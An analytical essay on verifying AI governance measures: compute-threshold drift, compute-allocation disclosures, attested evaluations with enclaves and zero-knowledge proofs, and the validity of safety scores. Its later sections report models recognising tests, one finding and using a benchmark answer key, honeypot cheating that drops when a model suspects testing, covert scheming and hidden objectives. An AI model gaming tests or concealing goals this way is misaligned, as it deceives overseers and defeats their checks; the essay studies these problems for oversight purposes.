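These arguments are strongest if compute serves only as a first filter. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model shouldn't be classified that way. Unless negotiators add a similar case-by-case review, a treaty that prohibits runs above a certain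 size has all the weaknesses of compute as a proxy.

Compute can predict a model's average performance well but still predict its performance poorly on the tasks that matter. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts performance across many tasks moderately at best, and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A government worried about biological weapons mostly wants to know how a model performs on a few particular tasks. Even if compute predicted that performance perfectly, the harm would still depend on who had access to the model and how well other people had prepared. Ansari quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

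### How a fixed cap drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. Let g be the factor by which the necessary compute falls each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that g was about 3, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses the same figure. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today. Its last column gives the time until a single H100 could train a model with that capability in a year, running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

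| g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.1 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.9 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 years |

After three years at the highest rate, one H100 could do the whole training run in about a day and a half, and inspectors who can find large data centres would have little chance of finding a single chip. A decline that fast probably couldn't last three years, but even at the lowest rate a cap loses two thirds of its strictness every year.

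Estimating g requires comparing the training compute of models with equal capabilities. The falling price of a model's answers doesn't measure g, because a company can charge less when chips become cheaper, when it runs a smaller model or when it accepts a lower profit, and none of these requires less training compute. Developers sometimes even train a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient so that it will be cheaper to run.

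A cap meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall by the factor g each year. The EU's AI Act is instead concerned with high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues would use the Act's compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the threshold would have to rise with the compute of the largest runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. They recommended raising it to 10²⁶ in 2025.

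Starting from 10²⁵, a threshold that fell by a factor of g = 3 each year would reach 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, not far above the 10²³ at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. A threshold that grew 4.5-fold each year would reach about 9 × 10²⁶ over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of about 2,500, far more than any error in the count, so negotiators need to say which aim they have before they discuss a number.

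A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms, and that some ideas require large experiments. But a limit on the size of a single run does not restrict research that uses many small runs.

### Capability from outside the run

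A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a system that relies on repeated attempts. Both figures are illustrative, but a system trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall well below every threshold that the review covers. None of those thresholds imposes duties based on the compute spent when people use a model.

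*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined index, a weighted sum of two logarithms:

index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

If a measure weights training and use equally, a hundred times more compute in use makes up for a hundred times less in training. Counting both seems reasonable, but compute in use isn't a property of the training run. A customer may decide next year to let the model work a thousand times longer, and a certificate issued at the end of training can't record that decision.

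Changing a finished model also takes little compute. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of pre-training. Reinforcement learning can take more, and Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's compute went into post-training. They add that such methods can greatly improve particular skills with modest compute. An operation spent on post-training may therefore increase capability much more than one spent on pre-training, although both count equally towards the legal total.

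With distillation, much of the compute behind a model's abilities went into training another model. In the earlier example, the developer of the 70-billion-weight model benefited from 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta had paid for. The Commission's exemption for parent models is defensible. A company that buys answers from a rival usually can't find out how the rival trained its model, and adding Llama's total to that of every small model it helped to train would bring thousands of them under the rule. But if an agreement caps new runs while strong models remain available, developers can get around the cap with little compute by distilling those models.

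Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that abilities once limited to the largest systems have already spread to models that need little compute, partly through compression and partly through software that lets a model work as an agent. A compute threshold gives no warning for these models.

### Limiting research instead of runs

Some proposals therefore cover both large training runs and the research that makes training more efficient. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying training runs alone would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and the first permitted run would use all the improvements at once.

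Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November, propose to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They describe four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code, the datasets, any further jobs started and the AI agent, if any, that launched the work.
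2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its computing power stood idle.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
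4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their illustration, a company starts by using 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities work, including 2 per cent that served customers but whose output the company then used for training. Under the proposal, the share for capabilities work falls to 20 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to about half. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI. They wrote quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

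Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under such a limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under such a limit. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports exactly 15 per cent, the cap, could actually be using 21 per cent, which is two fifths above the cap. That would still be a large slowdown compared with the 66 per cent in the illustration, but a rival might not accept the difference.

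The random sample of projects lets outsiders do some checking themselves. Dean and Larsen would choose the projects in proportion to their compute, so the sampling formula for false training steps applies too. If a tenth of the supposed non-capabilities compute is really capabilities work, 30 draws have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If the share is a hundredth, the chance is 26 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's description.

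That makes the definition the hardest part of the scheme. Dean and Larsen concede that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. For instance, training a model to stop cheating on programming tests makes it safer but also makes it a better programmer. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work as capabilities. They think the exact wording matters little as long as no company can use compute in the other categories to make large gains, but checking that condition requires much the same judgement as applying the definition. Misclassification is also among the evasions that worry them most, since it can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

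Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a more detailed definition and accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss useful capabilities research. They also point out that a company could count everything it does as capabilities work. This would avoid most arguments about edge cases, but a cap would then also limit safety research and customer service. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on all improvements, which a government might enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models. An auditor could check that rule with far fewer judgements about the purpose of each job, but companies would have no compute for safety experiments during the pause.

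## What does an attested safety evaluation certify?

A government worried about what a model can do could ask for test results rather than compute figures. The developer usually holds the model and often runs the tests too, so a dishonest developer could test a more cautious model than the one it sells, repeat a test until the score looks good, or report a false score. Using an outside tester creates another problem, because either the developer has to share its weights or the tester has to share the questions, and a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

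Engineers can remove much of this difficulty with the same tools that record training runs. They hash the model, the questions and the scoring program, run the test inside a trusted execution environment or produce a zero-knowledge proof that it was run correctly, and publish the score with the hashes.

### A test that neither side sees in full

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

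1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
2. A trusted execution environment starts from publicly documented software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement that identifies both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this environment can read them, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
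4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. It signs the score with the hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program, and enters the result in a public log.

The main argument for attested evaluation is that an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The two parties can therefore share a result even when they would refuse to share what produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described a similar arrangement for questions that contain sensitive or even classified material. For example, a weapons laboratory could test a model for knowledge of a classified method without revealing the method to the developer.

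Schnabl and colleagues tried their protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each test and compared the results with those of a less compressed version on a rented GPU:

| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
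|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report the overhead as 21.7 times, but that ratio matches their $2.61 price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times on AI chips with built-in protection. But the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, so the AViD participants' doubts about training on secure hardware also apply to running those models.

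Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon. The parties could repeat the test on several manufacturers' hardware and let each reader choose which signature to trust, but then a flaw in any of those systems could leak both the weights and the questions.

### A proof in place of secure hardware

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a developer could attest to an evaluation without trusted hardware. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer proves that weights with a given hash produced each answer, then bundles the proofs with the score. The researchers demonstrated this on small models, including image classifiers and the language model nanoGPT. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set totaled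 less than 100 megabytes. A language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated, so long answers took a lot of computation to prove.

The proofs kept the weights secret but revealed the general type of model. The developer also had to decide whether to publish the model's individual answers. A rival could use them to train a copy, but outsiders could also search them for problems the test's designers had not considered. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy but much worse results for some groups of people. If the developer proves only the overall figure, nobody else can discover this.

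Newer systems handle larger models. Liang and colleagues' proof system certifies a model's score on texts the auditor chooses, and it can also be used for fairness and safety audits. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, producing a proof took 53 seconds and checking it took less than half a second.

### The certified sentence

With either method, a valid result supports a sentence of this form:

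**Model h, given test b under settings e and scored by program s, obtained score x.**

In the Amazon trial, h was the hash of the 4-bit Llama model, b the hash of the ToxicChat prompts, s the hash of the program that judged the replies, and x was 2.4 per cent. A regulator would rather know how often customers will get toxic replies from Llama, and each term leaves a gap between the attested result and that rate.

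| Term | What the record fixes | What could differ in use |
|---|---|---|
| h, the model | One exact set of weights | A compressed copy, later fine-tuning, a newer version |
| b, the test | One exact list of questions | The requests that users actually send |
| e, the settings | The system prompt, tools, safeguards and number of attempts, if the parties recorded them | Any of these |
| s, the scoring program | One rule for what counts as a failure | What a victim or a court would count |
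| x, the score | The result of this run | The result of the next run |

The tested model can be a compressed version of the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave compress the full model and sign the hashes of both versions, so that the developer can have the compressed version tested and deploy the full one. The signature shows that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the trial, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because they also had different limits on text length.

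Later fine-tuning changes the hash, so a verifier can tell that the weights are no longer the ones tested, but not whether the change matters. A developer who updates a model every week needs a new test every week, or a good argument that the old score still holds. With LoRA fine-tuning, a developer can keep the small set of added weights in a separate file, which a verifier who hashes only the original weights would miss.

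A model's settings can matter as much as its weights. The signed statement in the Amazon trial has no separate field for settings, so the auditor has to write them into the hashed program. A provider normally places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and may change it at any time. A model tested without tools may later have a web browser and permission to run programs.

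Safeguards outside the model can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses an example from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its Claude Fable model. The card described a classifier, a separate program that looked for people using Fable to develop frontier language models. When it detected such use, Fable's performance would silently get worse. A tester whose questions resembled that work could have recorded a much lower score than the weights were capable of.

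The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a model fulfils a harmful request 2 per cent of the time, and a user can try n times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18 per cent for 10 attempts and 87 per cent for 100. But a 2 per cent score could also mean that the model always fulfils 2 per cent of the requests and never the others, in which case repeating them changes nothing. The score alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the tester has to send each request several times and report the results separately.

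A toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent on 500 prompts means 12 toxic replies. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger set, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate in that set runs from about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. An auditor who needs a more precise estimate has to test more prompts.

### Tying the tested model to the model in use

A customer or an inspector also needs to know whether the model answering today is model h. Schnabl and colleagues would have the provider load the model into another enclave, which stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the public log. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the test score. South and colleagues suggested random challenges as an approach that needs less computation. The provider answers as usual, and a customer can later select a reply and demand a proof that model h produced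 it.

Until recently, proofs of this kind were too slow to be practical for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with outside cryptographers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the replies. Users can't reliably detect either from the text. With FlashProve, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and proves that they produced a given reply without revealing the weights themselves.

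The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. Each request of 1,024 tokens yields a proof of about 19 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can check in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

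This is fast enough for a safety test, since 2,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would occupy one H100 for a little over five hours. Few providers would pay 72 times the normal cost to prove every reply to every customer, but proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7 per cent to the cost. If 1 per cent of replies came from another model, 459 checks that the provider can't predict would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution, by the sampling formula for training steps.

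*Sable* (Solberg 2026), a paper on a competing system, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text. That would suit a multiple-choice question, where the answer can be a single letter. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that normally make a model's answers vary, and a provider who cuts a reply short can still get a valid proof for the shorter version.

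Like earlier proof systems, FlashProve also has a more basic limitation, because its proofs cover a whole-number version of the model rather than the one providers normally run. On two sets of text, the whole-number version's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. Unless the provider serves the whole-number version, the proofs apply to a model that is similar but not identical to the one customers use.

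The FlashProve team proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The company calls the work "intermediate progress".

Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds. But it doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public. The system also uses whole-number versions of models. For two other models, these versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, which suggests that average ability is mostly preserved but is little evidence about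 rare harmful replies.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove what the provider really runs. The provider commits to its weights, hidden system prompt, number formats and sampling rule, which covers h and much of e. It then serves the model normally while a background program proves that randomly selected parts of the computation are correct to within rounding error. The largest model with a complete measured proof in Song's main results has 0.6 billion weights.

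Song designed this scheme to catch providers who cut costs. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. If that limit is lowered to a tenth, producing the proofs takes 6.6 times as much work. A safety inspector would probably need a much lower limit still, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into harmful instructions. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output. External classifiers would also need their own commitments.

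### Altered, substituted and selected results

An attested test largely prevents a developer from altering a score, since the enclave or the proof ties the score to the hashes. Proofs of individual replies make it risky for a provider to serve a different model to customers who might ask for a proof. They don't show which model the provider runs for everyone else, including its own staff.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Suppose a model gives toxic replies 2.4 per cent of the time, and the developer draws 500 fresh prompts for each of 20 attested runs. On average, a run will have 12 toxic replies, but the best of the 20 will typically have about 6, or 1.2 per cent. All 20 scores are genuine, so the developer can publish the best one with a valid signature.

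To prevent selective reporting, the developer can register every test and its settings in a dated log before the test starts, as with the inputs to a training run. The verifier then expects a published score for each entry and counts a missing score as a failure. The parties also have to agree on which tests are required, or the developer could register only those it expects to pass. Keeping the questions secret also helps, because a developer that has them can run the test privately, adjust the model and register the test only once it is sure of the result.

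Even with these precautions, the attestation doesn't certify that the model is safe. An auditor could register 500 cookery questions as a biosecurity test, and the enclave would correctly sign the score. A regulator who had read the questions would notice, but would find it much harder to tell whether a serious set of biology questions predicts how much the model could help a competent attacker. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and the regulator make that judgement without criticism from other scientists, because the questions are kept secret to stop developers from training on them.

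## Why can a correctly recorded safety score still be invalid?

Suppose an auditor and a regulator have chosen 500 serious biology questions, an enclave has run them on the right model, and the signed score is low. The regulator concludes that the model would be of little use to someone building a weapon. The signature does not certify the assumptions behind that conclusion. "Of little use" must have a clear meaning, the questions must resemble what an attacker would ask, and the judge must score the answers correctly. The testers must also have got the model to do its best, and the model must behave the same way outside the test.

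### The property may have no agreed definition

Most published safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Only 79 took their definitions of harm, or the proxies they measured, from an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 166, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed. 36 benchmarks distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A benchmark without a severity scale counts an insult and a workable recipe for poison as one failure each.

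The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard their counts as rough indications. They also note that halving a toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

A developer can also measure something carefully without having said what result would matter. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, teams of experts wrote reports with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model has not reached Anthropic's next risk threshold for biology, but asks what higher score would have shown that it had. A developer could answer this by recording that score in a dated log before the test, alongside the hashes.

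### The test may not resemble real use

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 use prepared prompts to test only for known risks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that are already understood, and 5 cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests. Only 2 look for dangers nobody has anticipated. In 143 benchmarks, the test ends after the model answers one message, but an attacker who gets a refusal will usually reword the request and try again.

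Public benchmarks omit some subjects entirely. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 62 per cent of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to state falsehoods. No question in these public benchmarks dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, the abilities behind most fears about losing control of AI.

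Even a good set of questions may contain them in the wrong proportions. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each result by how often people really make such requests:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

The calculation combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with each category's share of requests, estimated from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05 per cent of all requests, so it would comply with a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 messages. For hateful content the figure is about once in 15,000. The results for the other two categories, violent and sexual content, don't follow from the listed inputs, apparently because the two shares are swapped. Whichever way the shares are assigned, compliance in the most frequent category is 800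 to 1,000 times as common as compliance with self-harm requests, although the rates at which the model fails to refuse differ only ninefold.

The number of users also matters. In a benchmark about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model as 14 times larger, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on several rough assumptions, but it shows why two models with the same certified score can pose very different risks to the public.

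Tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, often use a second model to play a customer. Caban reports that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated customer, and that the simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A study of ten agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. In one documented case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks, and an enclave would still have signed that score.

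### The judges may be unreliable

Someone or something has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Testers often give this job to another language model, then compare its verdicts with a person's. The percentage of matching verdicts can look impressive even if the judge is useless. Suppose that two judges each mark 5 per cent of the answers as harmful, but choose them at random. They will still agree on

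0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent

of the answers, because most answers get a "harmless" from both. Statisticians therefore correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two judges, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two judges agree on 91 per cent of the answers, κ is only about 0.05, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

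Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published between 2022 and 2026, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Three language models coded the papers independently of him, and the four sets of codes matched closely on this point (0.834 on a scale similar to kappa's). He also judged that 80 per cent of the papers used a wrong, incomplete or missing measure of agreement. That figure is much less certain, because the four coders' estimates ranged from 61 to 84 per cent. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the quotations that the models supplied as evidence were not in the papers, which lends some support to his doubts about using models as judges.

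Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so his sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the field. Five of the 55 papers rate nothing, and several others score by a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, so agreement between judges doesn't apply to them. A fixed rule can still be wrong. In a comparison that Caban cites, a program that looked for set phrases reached a κ of 0.049 against human judges. The best single model reached 0.567 and a panel of three models reached 0.432, while two people reached 0.835 with each other.

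Caban also proposes that errors from different stages multiply:

overall validity ≤ validity of the tasks × validity of the simulation × validity of the judging

If the three values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. He calls this a heuristic, and the number shouldn't be taken literally, because the stages may share errors and an agreement statistic is not a proportion that can be multiplied by the proportion of good tasks. But he is right that careful judging can't fix bad questions.

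### The testers may not draw out the model's abilities

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the testers gave it poor tools. Teams in Anthropic's biology exercise reported significant operational problems, some of which the company attributes to the products and tools around the model. The low feasibility score might therefore rise with better software.

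Developers test a version of the model with reduced safety training so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, calls this version "helpful-only". In a test of planning a covert influence campaign, it did better than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The ordinary version might have refused, which would be little evidence of what a thief could do with the weights after removing the safety training.

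The variant's weights have a different hash from the weights that customers use. If a regulator accepts only scores for the released model's hash, it will reject the better evidence of what a malicious actor could do with that model. The regulator should probably ask for scores for both models, with a signed record of how the developer made the variant.

A success is also stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. Writing one working cyberattack proves that a model can do it, but 500 failures don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt may still succeed.

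### Models can recognise a test

A model may also do badly or behave well because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case from BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for the effect on behaviour. Let P(test) be how often a model does something under test-like conditions, and P(use) how often it does the same thing on the same tasks under conditions that resemble ordinary use. Then

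evaluation differential = P(test) − P(use).

In the paper's example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, that rate is 25 per cent and the claim is false, even though the test result appeared to support it.

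More testing of the same kind can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. The first always shows a behaviour in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the second shows it half the time in both. If half the trials look like tests, both models average 50 per cent, however many trials the testers run. To tell the models apart, the testers have to report results for the two settings separately.

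There is good evidence that models recognise tests, and somewhat less about how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic used a method for reading a model's internal states and found signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16 per cent of tests for destructive coding, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. But these measurements did not include how the model would have behaved without the recognition. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, came closer to measuring this. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

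Developers' recent reports give higher figures for awareness. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had commented on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of the test seemed to shape one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of them. The figures for three slightly older models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The 13 and 43 per cent come from different methods, so their ratio means little, but the figures for Mythos 5.2 and the three older models are comparable and show an increase.

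cheema objects that Anthropic reports little or nothing about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the information a regulator would need to correct a score. A suspicious model might behave better than usual to please the testers, but it might also behave worse because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

A small experiment gives a first idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of trials. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of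 agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1 it barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34 per cent figure may also underestimate cheating in real use, since Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line.

OpenAI's models have the same problem. Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, meaning whether it has the aims its developers intended.

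Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that would narrow the developer's claim rather than produce a new score. The auditor rewrites the test tasks to look like ordinary use, checks whether independent people can tell the two versions apart, and runs both on the same model. The auditor then removes suspicious details one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. The audit needs a believable everyday version of each task, which some tests lack, such as one that puts a model in charge of a fictional company and leaves evidence of a plot to replace it. For those tests, the auditor would have to report that the effect of testing is unknown.

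### What zero failures can show

The effect of recognition on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a model would fail in 1 per cent of real situations, recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It can then fail only in the remaining 10 per cent of tests, and the testers will observe a failure rate of

0.10 × 1 per cent = 0.1 per cent.

The certified score is ten times too good, although every transcript behind it is genuine.

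A score of zero needs similar care. As with random checks of training steps, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, which is close to

3 / n.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent, or 3/n for n trials. If the model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails in those, the limit rises to 3 / (n × (1 − r)).

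| Trials without a failure | Limit if the model recognises no tests | If it recognises half | If it recognises 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

These limits hold only for the conditions of the test, and only if the trials are independent. A thousand small variations on one prompt may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The last two columns also require an estimate of r, which testers can't get from the model's remarks, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

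OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases when tested on difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier model without its usual safeguards. That is a large improvement under the test's conditions, but how high the true rate could be depends on the number of cases tested. Zero failures in 50 cases would leave a rate of 6 per cent plausible, and zero in 3,000 would leave 0.1 per cent plausible. In a revision made six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

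### Can good behaviour rule out a hidden objective?

Regulators may also want to know that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues when it can and conceals when someone might notice. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour can't establish this. Their argument has three steps:

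1. A behavioural test produces only a record of what the model did.
2. A model that conceals its objective throughout the test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
3. The record therefore can't show which of the two the testers have, and more records of the same kind don't help.

Everything depends on how reliably a model could conceal its objective. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has one, and q the chance that a model with a hidden objective would pass every test. If a model without one always passes, the probability after a clean record is

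pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Starting from a suspicion of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Chance that a model with a hidden objective passes every test | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 14% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

If concealment is perfect, a clean record is not evidence of safety, as Seth and Sankarapu argue. If concealment sometimes fails, a clean record is evidence, possibly strong evidence. Concealment by today's models does sometimes fail, for instance when they write that they suspect a test. But a clean record contains no information about q, so a verifier who has nothing else can't tell which row of the table applies. The argument therefore seems too strong as a claim about all behavioural evidence, but correct about a verifier who has only a list of passed tests.

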